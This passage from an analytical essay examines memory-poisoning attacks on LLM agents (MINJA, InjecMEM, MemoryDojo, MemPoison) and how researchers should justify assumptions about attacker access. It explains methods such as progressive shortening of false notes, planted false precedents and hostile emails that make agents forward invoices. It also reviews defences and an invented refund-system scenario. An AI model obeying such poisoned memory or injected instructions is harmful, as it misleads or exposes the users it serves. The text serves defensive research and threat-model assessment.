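AgentPoison's attacker needs write access to the agent's memory and a later query that contains a trigger. Chen and colleagues justify assuming write access by noting that a third party may host the memory and that anyone can edit Wikipedia. The Wikipedia example applies to an agent that retrieves encyclopedia passages, but nobody can add a case to a hospital agent's memory by editing Wikipedia. An employee of the company hosting that memory might be able to add one, but could perhaps also read or delete the patient data stored there.

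### MINJA: poisoning a memory with ordinary queries

MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, has neither requirement. The attacker is an ordinary user who sends queries and reads the replies. In the paper's main example, the attacker wants the agent to fetch patient B's prescription whenever someone asks for patient A's.

The difficulty is that the agent writes its own records, and an honest question about A normally produces correct reasoning about A. The attacker therefore needs the agent itself to produce a record of the form

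(a_A, [b; R_B])

where a_A is an ordinary question about patient A, R_B is the reasoning that would answer the same question about patient B, and b is a bridging step that connects them. Here the bridging step is a statement that A's data is saved under B. BadChain also inserts a step, but puts it after the correct reasoning. MINJA's comes first, so that everything after it concerns the wrong patient.

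To get the first record, the attacker asks about A and adds a false note that A's data has moved to B. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, looks up B and stores the exchange. The attacker then asks again with a shorter note. This time the agent can retrieve the earlier exchange as an example, so it needs less prompting to make the same mistake. The attacker keeps shortening the note until only the ordinary question remains. Dong and colleagues call this progressive shortening.

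The final record pairs a normal question with poisoned reasoning, so a doctor's later question about patient A is likely to retrieve it. The trigger is patient A's identifier, which the doctor has to type anyway, whereas BadChain and AgentPoison both need someone to add an unusual phrase to the victim's query.

The researchers tested EHRAgent, the shopping agent RAP, and a question-answering agent they built. For each agent and dataset, they tried nine pairs of victim and target terms. Injection success is the share of attack queries for which the agent produced the intended reasoning. Attack success is the share of later victim queries whose answers contained that reasoning.

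| Agent and model | Dataset | What the attacker changes | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | MIMIC-III (hospital records) | The patient | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | eICU (intensive care records) | The medication | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, GPT-4 | Webshop (online shopping) | The product | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, GPT-4o | Webshop | The product | 99.3% | 98.9% |
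| Question-answering agent, GPT-4 | MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | The answer, by four letters | 100.0% | 68.9% |
| Question-answering agent, GPT-4o | MMLU | The answer, by four letters | 100.0% | 68.9% |

The average success rate was 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for the attack itself. The attack success rate was lowest for the patient swap, which the paper uses to illustrate the danger.

The attacker also sent many messages. For each pair of patients, Dong and colleagues used 15 questions and shortened the note four times. Submitting all five versions of every question would take 75 messages. EHRAgent stored every exchange and its memory held only 54 honest records, so poisoned records could have outnumbered honest ones.

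### Whether users share a memory

MINJA works against other users only if the agent retrieves one user's records for another. Dong and colleagues state this assumption and say that shared memory is common in agent frameworks. They also say that ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting lets all users share their saved memories.

That description of ChatGPT is wrong. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the setting determines whether a person's conversations help train OpenAI's models. Memory personalises ChatGPT's responses, and OpenAI describes it as a separate setting and puts it in a different menu. A conversation used for training might influence a later model's weights, but that would be training-data poisoning, and it would leave no stored record for the agent to retrieve.

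If ChatGPT is excluded, the paper's support for shared memory consists of frameworks such as EHRAgent and RAP. These show that researchers build agents with shared memory, but they aren't evidence that any commercial product does. A threat model for a particular product would need its documentation, or a test with two accounts, to establish that one user's records can reach another.

A shared memory is plausible inside an organisation. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argue that doctors and nurses using the same agent benefit from each other's queries. But an attacker there would be a staff member or someone using a staff account, and the hospital could trace the queries. The invented refund system is more exposed because any customer can add a case, and the system may use it to decide another customer's request.

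Dong and colleagues add that an attacker could get around separate memories by hijacking an account. That would work, but the attacker would no longer be an ordinary user and could usually read the victim's data directly. Poisoning the memory might still appeal to an attacker who expects to lose access, because the poisoned records could remain after the victim changes the password.

### Attacking a memory that is already in use

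In January 2026, Sunil and colleagues tested MINJA on an EHRAgent whose memory already contained legitimate records. They used one pair of patients and one question, about the length of a patient's last intensive care stay. The memory started with six records, two about the victim and four general medical queries.

| Honest records at the start | Attack messages | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
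|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 62% | 52.9% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13.3% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27.3% |

The prompt has room for a limited number of records, so honest records can displace poisoned ones. If the agent picked three records at random from six honest and four poisoned ones, it would include at least one poisoned record 83% of the time (1 − (6 × 5 × 4)/(10 × 9 × 8) = 0.83). The attack did much worse than this, which Sunil and colleagues attribute to how the agent ranks records.

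The agent measures similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A question with a 100-character false note added is 100 edits away from the same question without the note. A legitimate question about the same patient might be only 30 edits away, so the agent would choose that first. When the agent retrieves ten records, it takes almost everything in its memory, including the poisoned records.

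Honest records can also weaken the attack after retrieval, since they give the model correct examples to follow. With ten records retrieved, GPT-4o-mini had an injection success rate of 100% but an attack success rate of only 38%.

This is good evidence that an empty memory exaggerates the danger, but the percentages are unlikely to carry over to other systems. Many agents rank records by embeddings instead of edit distance. The stored attack messages also apparently all contained part of the false note, whereas MINJA's full procedure ends with a question that looks normal. The number of trials is unclear, because Sunil and colleagues describe 50 versions of the attack but report one rate of 6.67%, which is impossible with 50 trials.

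They also argue that a hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to attack, but that depends on whether those records resemble the victim's question. A million records about other subjects offer little competition to the attacker's, and a new patient may have no honest records at all.

This varied widely in Dong and colleagues' tests. They raised the number of honest queries from 25 to 100, none of them about the victim. On MIMIC-III, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, perhaps because questions about different patients look very similar there. It fell only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU and barely changed in the online shop. In the refund system, a poisoned case about a broken mug would compete with many similar honest cases, while one about an unusual product might compete with none.

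*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed for memories that are already full. The attacker sends one message in two parts. The first mentions many aspects of a topic, such as health, so that later questions on the topic will retrieve it. The second is a short string that makes the model give a chosen answer. The attacker can't see the memory but can inspect the underlying model, which is realistic if the agent uses an open-weight model. Because the attacker can't know which records will surround the string, a gradient-based search tests it at different positions in many simulated prompts.

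The main test used MemoryOS, a system for managing agents' memories, after the researchers had filled it with conversations from 19 subject areas. The agent retrieved the poisoned record for 46.5% of questions on the topic and gave the chosen answer in 76.6% of those cases:

0.465 × 0.766 = 0.356

The 76.6% figure measures only effect, while the 35.6% figure also includes selection. Retrieval also became less frequent over time, falling from 61.4% for the first question on the topic to 35.4% across the first 50.

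Plain instructions and BadChain-style examples never produced the chosen answer in this test, even when the agent retrieved them. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the long prompts and the unpredictable position of the poisoned text. MemoryOS also supplies old conversations as background, whereas EHRAgent presents its records as examples to follow, which may give poisoned reasoning more influence.

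### Hostile content in a private memory

An agent can read a hostile web page or email and save its contents to its user's memory, even when every user has a separate memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested this attack on two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. They assume the attacker can't type as the user or see the memory, and they exclude memories shared by several people.

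The researchers identify four ways for text to get into memory. The agent may obey an instruction to remember something, decide some information is worth keeping, summarise a long conversation, or turn a finished task into a reusable skill. An attacker doesn't always need to give a command, because an agent with a loose policy on what to remember may save false information that looks useful.

One of their attacks is effectively a poisoned demonstration. The hostile content describes an invented past task, the approach taken and its successful outcome, in the format the agent uses to record its own experience. OpenClaw saved this false precedent in 31.7% of tests and later acted on it in 11.7% of those, or 3.7% of all tests. Hermes saved it in 73.3% of tests and later acted on it in 35.5% of those, or 26.0% of all tests.

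Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from the agents' design. Hermes saves information more readily and puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. Once the text is in Hermes's memory, it is therefore almost certain to be included in the prompt.

A more direct attack worked better on both agents. It told the agent to save something once the user gave an ordinary reply such as agreement, and it succeeded end to end in 70.5% of tests on Hermes and 9.4% on OpenClaw. A false precedent is harder to detect, though. PromptArmor, the best of the study's four prompt-injection detectors, caught 84.4% of attacks with explicit signals but only 42.5% of those without.

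Dash and colleagues cite real-world incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but they don't describe victims or losses. Their tests also simplified how some of the hostile text reached the agent. For web pages, emails and Slack messages, they placed the text next to the user's query and labelled it as external data, so the agent didn't have to fetch it.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked how a single hostile tool result affected a series of later tasks. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems. In one set of tests, the memory started empty and all the tasks came from one area, such as banking. In another, the agent first stored about 50 harmless conversations and then worked on tasks from four areas.

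| Memory system | Later tasks affected, empty start, basic attack | Later tasks affected, empty start, optimised attack | Later tasks affected, after about 50 conversations | Runs with at least one affected task, after about 50 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
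| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

The mixture of tasks explains part of the drop, since Letta's rate had already fallen to about 15% on mixed tasks without the earlier conversations. But adding those conversations reduced the rate for all five systems, which supports Sunil and colleagues' finding with a newer model and much more varied tests.

The last column shows why a low per-task rate can be misleading. With Memora, the attack affected about one task in 19, but it succeeded at least once in nearly half the runs. One success may be enough for an attacker who wants a single payment or leaked document.

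Yang and colleagues also found that when an attacker plants an instruction in memory, the agent can produce the supporting examples itself. Suppose an email falsely says that the user wants a copy of every invoice sent to a certain address. The agent saves this preference, follows it, and stores a record of having done so. Next time it may retrieve the preference and the record together, and the record makes the instruction look like established practice. In Letta, such later records appeared in 23% of poisoned retrievals with the basic attack and 54% with the optimised one.

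### Why the success rates differ

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger effects. It tested 1,227 attacks on ten models and found that, without a defence, 62.6% of poisoned tests produced the attacker's intended behaviour. GPT-5 was the most vulnerable, at 66.9%, so the weakness isn't limited to small models.

How Gao and colleagues chose their cases partly explains the high rate. They began with 12,760 cases and used automatic filters and human reviewers to select the final set. The reviewers checked, among other things, that an agent could write the text to memory and that the attack would produce a distinct, harmful change in behaviour. The selected cases are a good test of defences, but their average rate is weak evidence of how often an arbitrary hostile email would succeed.

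The attackers also have different amounts of access. MINJA's attacker can send dozens of messages about one patient, while MemoryDojo's gets one piece of text into one tool result. Dong and colleagues then count only later questions about that patient, while Yang and colleagues count every later task, including many where the text is irrelevant. Equally vulnerable agents could therefore have a rate of 5% in MemoryDojo and 57% in MINJA.

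Vulnerability also depends on whether a memory system keeps the original text or extracts facts from it. Gao and colleagues found that memories storing intact passages were the most vulnerable. In a MemoryDojo test that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the hostile text word for word, but its search returned only short facts that didn't include the text. A system can therefore store poisoned text for months without ever putting it in a prompt.

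### Isolation, provenance and write controls

Giving each user a separate memory is the most direct defense against MINJA, because an ordinary user can then poison only their own records. It doesn't protect against a malicious email that the user's own agent reads and saves. It also removes much of the reason for storing cases, since the agent can't learn from other people's. In the refund system, most customers would have no past cases.

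Recording where each memory came from helps with outside content, because an agent could give more weight to something its user typed than to something it found on a web page. Dash and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. Provenance is less useful in a shared memory of customer cases, because cases from honest and dishonest customers have the same kind of source. The retailer could limit how many cases one account contributes, although Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could use several accounts.

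An agent can also create poisoned examples itself. When it follows a poisoned preference and stores the result, the new record appears to come from the agent's own experience. A provenance system would have to mark that record as depending on the original email, and keep the mark when the agent summarises or merges its memories.

Write controls check information before the agent saves it. Gao and colleagues compared several defences against three kinds of attack. The first puts all the harmful content in one record. The second splits it among records that each look harmless, and the third uses a record that has an effect only in a certain situation, such as preparing a monthly report. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded, averaged across the ten models.

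| Defence | One harmful record | Harm divided among records | Harm in a certain situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Sunil and colleagues' input moderation | 14.7% | 31.6% | 39.6% |
| Sunil and colleagues' memory sanitisation | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% |
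| Combined defences | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check nearly eliminates the first kind of attack but leaves more than a fifth of the second and third kinds, because a record can look harmless when the agent saves it. Favouring reliable sources helps mainly with the second kind, which depends on the agent retrieving several fragments together. Combining the two defences reduced overall accuracy on clean tasks by less than one percentage point in these tests.

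Defences that ask a model to judge whether a record is trustworthy can reject every record or accept malicious ones. Sunil and colleagues tested a trust score with two models. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 records it considered, which kept out malicious records but left the memory empty. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 of 151 records with a perfect score, and 54 of those were malicious. The score also drew on the dataset's correct answers, which a working hospital agent wouldn't have for a new question.

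Detectors that look for a known attack have a similar weakness. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of the patient swap, and it flagged 131 of 135 attack queries on MIMIC-III. With the same description, it flagged none in the online shop. With a general instruction to look for risk, it flagged 53 of 135 attack queries in the shop, but also 34 of 50 honest queries on MIMIC-III.

Checking against an independent record, where one exists, is more promising. Sunil and colleagues suggest that the agent use a database that users can't change to confirm any claim that a patient's data has moved. MINJA's false note would fail that check even if it sounded plausible. The refund system could compare each case with the order history and the written policy before storing it, although many refund decisions involve judgement that no database can confirm.

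For those cases, the retailer could require an employee to approve each record before the system reuses it. The memory would grow more slowly and come to resemble the eight demonstrations in the template, except that the retailer's staff would have chosen the examples. A dishonest customer would then have to get a bad decision past the reviewer, but an employee who approves records could still poison the memory directly.

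## How to justify an assumption about prompt access

Most of the attacks described so far depend on the assumption that the attacker can already write to a template, a document collection or an agent's memory. Before attacks on prompts became common, researchers argued about similar assumptions in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, such as a photograph with slightly altered pixels. Some researchers wanted to test models against the most powerful attacker they could define, while others wanted evidence that such an attacker existed.

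### The case for assuming a strong attacker

Testing against a strong attacker can be useful even if no such attacker exists. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but someone who searches for it deliberately may find it quickly. If a strong attacker can't make the system fail, an accident probably won't either.

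Carlini and colleagues also warn against relying on the attacker's ignorance. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that designers should assume the attacker knows how a defence works. Designers should keep secret only something small, such as a key, that is easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract by querying the system. The retailer's eight demonstrations can't serve as a secret because anyone can download the template.

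Recent tests on language models support this advice. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences were Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, and Spotlighting, which marks which text the model should trust. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but an attack that searched for weaknesses succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

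These results justify generous assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and effort, but not about write access. Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access, in which the attacker sees the model's weights and gradients, its output probabilities, or only its final text. These levels describe what the attacker can learn about the model, not who can edit a template or a policy page. Kerckhoffs' principle also covers only knowledge, so a researcher can reasonably assume that an attacker knows the retailer's template, but needs separate evidence that the attacker can change it.

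A better argument for assuming write access is that product changes can widen that access. By early 2026, attackers had published hundreds of malicious skills, which are instructions for other people's AI agents, on ClawHub. A paper about such an attacker would have seemed contrived in 2022.

Attacks can also become cheaper. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models will let criminals tailor attacks to individual victims. Criminals could also look for easy bugs in thousands of small products, instead of one difficult bug in a product with millions of users. Poisoning one shop's refund examples would hardly be worth a person's effort, but it might be worth a few minutes of an AI agent's time. The researchers acknowledged that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely in 2025.

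### The case for realistic attackers

Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that assuming unrealistic attackers leads researchers to build the wrong defences. They examined more than fifty papers on defending image classifiers, nearly all of which assumed that the attacker could change an image only slightly. A common example was an altered stop sign that would fool a self-driving car. But someone who wanted to cause a crash could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask how likely a motivated attacker would be to choose the method in the paper over simpler ones.

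Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defence can withstand the attacks it was tested against and still fail against a cruder one. The best defence at the time for recognising handwritten digits had withstood many attempts to break it with small changes. When they changed the background freely and left the digit legible, the defended model got every image wrong. Drawing random lines across an image also fooled it, after a median of six attempts. Defences against poisoned prompts can have the same weakness. For example, shuffling the reasoning steps in a template's demonstrations does not stop an attacker who edits the instruction above them.

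Carlini and colleagues answer part of this objection in their 2019 guide, arguing that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. This works for images because a real attacker could make the small changes and many others. Most research on prompts, however, assumes an attacker who can do more than a real one. A model that resists someone who can rewrite all eight demonstrations should also resist someone who can alter only one, but a model that fails against the first attacker might still resist the second. A high success rate with full access therefore doesn't establish a practical risk.

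Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, partly disagreed with it. He thought that research on small changes could be useful basic science, and that tests without an attacker were often unrealistic too. He proposed choosing a defence according to how often attackers appear. In one comparison, a defence was worth its loss of accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

In 2025, Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, gave a simple formula for this kind of decision. Let A be the undefended model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the defence costs, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. Suppose that every attack on the undefended model succeeds, that the defended model treats attacked inputs like any others, and that all errors cost the same. The defence then breaks even when

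z = pA

If the model is 95% accurate and attackers send 1% of its inputs, the defence is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

Shuffle++, one of the defences against BadChain, lowered GPT-4's accuracy on StrategyQA by 3.8 percentage points, from 82.8%. By this formula, it would break even if attackers poisoned about 4.6% of questions (0.038/0.828). If a successful attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.5%. A retailer therefore needs an estimate of p before adopting such a defence, and an experiment that assumes access can't provide one.

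In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what criminals do and found no real incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. A security company also gave them about 9,000 web pages that its phishing detector could not confidently classify in July 2022. Most were unlike the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, attackers had used tricks known for decades.

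Cost is central to the argument of Apruzzese and colleagues, because real attackers choose the cheaper way to reach a goal. The researchers reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from four leading security conferences, and only three gave a cost in dollars. Attack papers usually counted queries to the model instead. Query counts were a poor guide to the time teams spent in a 2021 phishing contest, where the winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first.

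The evidence for the paper's claim that real attackers don't compute gradients is suggestive but incomplete. An incident database contains only what people notice and report, and an attacker who used gradients would have no reason to announce it. The researchers themselves acknowledged, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that detect network intrusions, but it cites the same researchers and adds no new observations of attackers.

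An attacker may also get a similar result without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best one. A threat model can therefore be wrong about the attacker's method and still identify a real weakness, but if it wrongly assumes write access, the attack can't begin.

### What practitioners report about access

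In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They recruited participants between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media, AI Slack communities and LinkedIn. The table shows how many said each part of their system was closed or open to outsiders; the rest gave other answers or none.

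| Part of the system | Closed to outsiders | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| Queries to the model | 48.1% | 39.5% |
| The model's outputs | 37.0% | 49.1% |
| The model itself | 75.5% | 7.7% |

The researchers compared these answers with the assumptions in published attacks. Of 16 papers on poisoning training data, 13 had the attacker alter 10–30% of it, and the other three assumed more than 30%. In the survey, companies tended to take either a large share of their data from public sources or none, so the middle range that most papers studied was the least common. The public share is also only an upper limit on what an attacker can alter, since nobody can edit every public source.

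However, closed training data wasn't always safe from outsiders. At least 42% of participants with closed data took some of it from public sources. A retailer would have the same problem if it restricted who can edit its policy pages but its staff copied text into them from suppliers' manuals. A threat model should therefore trace where text comes from, as well as who can log in to where it's stored.

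The survey doesn't measure access to prompts. Grosse and colleagues excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, and they asked about training data and models, not templates or agent memory. The 6.6% figure therefore doesn't estimate the chance that an outsider can edit a company's demonstrations. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) is newer, but its industry survey covered only 12 experts.

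Nobody appears to have surveyed a large sample of companies about who can change each part of their prompts. A good survey would distinguish respondents who have encountered a threat from those who are exposed to it only in theory. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) used separate codes for these two groups of practitioners.

### What NIST, MITRE and OWASP classifications offer

Standard classifications can help authors describe access precisely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI called AI 100-2, which it updated in 2025. The taxonomy covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For generative AI, the capabilities include control of the training data, control of the model, the ability to send queries, and resource control, which is the ability to change documents or web pages that the model reads while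 in use. An author could say that an attacker has resource control over the retailer's policy pages but no control of the model. The author would still have to explain how the attacker gained control of the pages.

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue that organises attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage) and technique (how). This is useful for describing an attack that starts with a stolen password and ends with a changed prompt. Some of the case studies in ATLAS describe real incidents and others describe exercises by researchers, so a paper that cites one should say which kind it is.

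The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes lists of the ten most important risks for different kinds of software. Prompt injection is first on its 2025 list for applications built on language models, which also includes supply chains, poisoned data and models, and weaknesses in the embeddings used for retrieval. A separate list for agents includes poisoned memory. Developers can use the lists to check that they haven't overlooked a route of attack, and the entries suggest countermeasures.

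A listing is evidence that experts consider a risk worth attention, but it doesn't show that a given product is exposed, and a risk's rank on an OWASP list doesn't measure how likely an attack is. The entries are also broad. Prompt injection covers both a customer's own message and a hidden command on a web page, so its high rank is weak evidence about whether a stranger can replace eight examples in a template.

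Academic surveys can have the same limitation. Hill and colleagues present their survey as a threat model and include BadChain, but they don't assess how an attacker would get the access it needs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), which covers 116 papers, describes attacks by the attacker's position, knowledge and goal, and by how long the effect persists. Persistence is a useful addition because a change to a template lasts and a hostile message may not. But the survey gives the attacker's position for jailbreaking as "external", which could describe both a customer and the author of a template, even though they can write to different parts of the prompt.

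### Grades of evidence for a route

Authors often justify access by citing other papers. *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor that makes a model reason at far greater length than necessary. It calls its threat model practical and realistic, and cites two papers on attacks through the AI supply chain. In its experiments, the attacker poisons between 10% and 40% of the fine-tuning data. The citations make this kind of attack conceivable, but they don't show that an outsider could alter so much of a particular company's data.

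The phrase "real-world" needs care too, because it can describe a demonstration on a real product. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve AI agents, cites a 2025 article whose title calls EchoLeak a real-world exploit. EchoLeak could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data after an attacker sent its user an email. Security researchers discovered it, and the known attack was a demonstration. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability and said that no customers had been affected.

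The table ranks the evidence for a route from weakest to strongest.

| Grade | What the author can show | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Attackers had similar access in another paper or system | BadThink's supply-chain attacker | Whether this product gives anyone that access |
| Product feature | Documentation or code lets outside text into the prompt | LangSmith's loading of public prompts | Whether an attacker can use the feature against a victim |
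| Demonstration on a live product | A tester got text into a product that people use | The payment description at Bunq, and EchoLeak | Whether criminals have tried it |
| Observed attack | A real attacker used the route | Malicious skills on ClawHub | How often this happens |
| Measured frequency | Researchers counted attacks in a known sample | About eight web pages per million with injections | Whether the rate applies elsewhere, and how many attempts succeed |

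Each grade applies to a particular route and a particular kind of text. For example, the malicious skills on ClawHub are observed attacks, but they are only an analogy for poisoned demonstrations.

The relevance of evidence can also matter more than its grade. A retailer learns more about its exposure from testing its own system than from an attack on a very different product.

### A procedure for justifying access

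An author can justify an assumption about access in eight steps. A risk assessor can use the same steps to check someone else's paper.

1. Name the type of product and the victim. Moia and colleagues distinguish six uses of language models, including chatbots, RAG systems and agents, because different designs face different threats. The victim matters as well. MINJA, for example, threatens other users only if they share a memory with the attacker.

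2. Name the text that the attacker writes, how much of it, and how often. Zhao and colleagues do this well for MONOLOGUE, whose attacker adds one document, leaves all the others alone, and can't try out drafts in the live collection. By contrast, Chen and colleagues call MIRAGE's single document a more realistic assumption than several. It is a weaker assumption, but an attacker who can't add documents can't add even one.

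3. Show the route with a documented case, a measurement or a working test, and state the grade of the evidence. If there is none, say so. Lu and colleagues do this for ToxicRAG by leaving deployed systems' write access outside their evaluation.

4. State how the system selects the text for a prompt, and whether the reported success rate includes that step.

5. List what else the same access permits, such as changing the model's answer.

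6. Compare the attack with the cheapest alternative. For poisoned demonstrations, the comparison should include a plain instruction in the same place. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses attack–defence trees, diagrams that start from an attacker's goal and branch into the ways of reaching it. A tree makes it harder to overlook a stolen password or a direct change to a database.

7. Report results as access is reduced. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) does this for queries. The most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 66% of attacks when the attacker had the full query budget and 87% when the attacker had only 150 queries. A paper on demonstrations could report what happens when the attacker controls eight examples, then two, then one, or can't choose where the trigger appears.

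8. Limit the claim to what the experiment tested. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security and found at least one methodological problem in every paper. One problem, which affected more than a fifth of them, was drawing conclusions about models that the tested ones didn't represent. Authors should name the exact version of each model and avoid extending the result to other products or routes.

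### Two routes into the refund system

Suppose the retailer also sells other companies' goods and charges the seller for each refund. A dishonest kettle seller wants the refund system to reject valid claims from customers with faulty kettles. The seller can't write these victims' messages, but might influence the demonstrations or the past cases.

In the first route, the seller publishes a free returns template whose eight examples treat electrical faults harshly, and hopes the retailer installs it. Public prompt libraries make this possible, but no one is known to have published poisoned refund examples. A plain instruction in the template would be simpler, but a reviewer would notice it more easily.

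The second route goes through the agent's memory. The seller's accomplices buy kettles, damage them and claim refunds. They describe the fault much as an honest customer would, but add a detail that rules out a refund, such as water damage. The system correctly refuses and stores each case. When an honest customer reports a faulty kettle, the search step may retrieve these refusals and the model may follow them.

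This invented system is designed so that one customer's case can reach another's prompt, and that feature is the evidence for assuming prompt access. Tests on research agents show that stored cases can mislead a model. The accomplices can only send messages, so they have no easy way to change the retailer's code or the model's answers. Poisoned examples are therefore a more sensible choice here than in many published scenarios.

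The following probabilities are invented. For the template, there is a 0.5% chance over a year that the retailer installs it. It is then certain to be selected, and the model wrongly refuses 40% of valid kettle claims. For the past cases, there is a 60% chance that the accomplices get enough of them into memory, a 25% chance that the system retrieves one for an honest claim, and a 20% chance that the model then refuses.

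| What the estimate includes | Template | Past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Effect only, with the examples already in the prompt | 40% | 20% |
| Selection and effect | 40% | 5% |
| Write access, selection and effect | 0.2% | 3% |
| The same, with an added check on write access | 0.04% | 0.3% |

When the estimate includes selection and write access, the past cases are 15 times more likely than the template to cause a wrongful refusal. An experiment that pasted the examples into the prompt would leave out both factors, and the template would look more dangerous. The least certain number is the chance of installing the template. Even if it were 5% instead of 0.5%, the template's total would be 2%, still below the 3% for the past cases.

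The last row applies if the retailer reviews downloaded examples, which reduces write access through the template to 0.1%, and stops storing cases from new accounts, which reduces write access through memory to 6%. Having staff approve each stored case would help less, because all of the accomplices' refusals are correct.

The seller may have an easier attack if the search step also retrieves product pages, which sellers usually write themselves. A false warranty condition on the kettle's page could then influence every claim about the kettle. The retailer should check whether the search step retrieves these pages before spending money on protecting the memory.

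It can also replace some of the estimates with facts. Reading the eight demonstrations would show whether they are too strict. Filing a distinctive test case from one account, then making similar claims from another, would show how often the system retrieves that case. Both tests would be quick and would give better evidence than a success rate from a published attack.

### Research on learning and claims about deployed risk

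A paper that uses poisoned examples to study how models learn can assume full control of the prompt without showing that an attacker could get it. Raff and colleagues similarly distinguish "lab" threat models, which help researchers understand a model's abilities and limits, from those that apply to real use. Gilmer and colleagues ask authors to either describe a realistic attacker or give a different reason for the work.

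Simplified experiments also make results easier to compare. *Position* (2025) argues that security problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than earlier ones. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) recommends breaking such problems into well-defined parts, but acknowledges that this could widen the gap between research and real threats. A real attacker usually has to get past several components, while an experiment may test only one.

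BadChain contains both kinds of work. Its finding that an inserted reasoning step makes the attack effective is about how models learn from examples, and it holds whoever wrote the prompt. Its suggestion that a malicious prompt service or a man-in-the-middle could harm users is about deployed risk, and needs evidence of access. A present-day version of that justification could read:

The target is an application that loads a chain-of-thought template from a public library and puts its demonstrations into every prompt. The attacker owns the template and can change the demonstrations, but can't change the application's code, the model or its answers. LangSmith lets applications load public prompts by name, although current versions require the developer to opt in. There is no known case of an attacker using this feature to poison demonstrations. In this scenario, the attacker also submits a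 question that ends with the trigger, so the victim is the company that runs the application. With the same access, the attacker could instead add a plain conditional instruction, which was more effective than BadChain in a published comparison on classification tasks. Poisoned demonstrations would be the better choice only if reviewers were more likely to miss them, which the experiments did not test. BadChain's reported success rates apply to the four models tested, with the poisoned template and the trigger already in the prompt.

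The new version is longer and makes a narrower claim. It leaves out the man-in-the-middle attacker and no longer claims that the attack harms an innocent user. To keep the claim about users, the researchers would have to find a service that handles both the template and each user's question, and show that its operator or an intruder could alter them.

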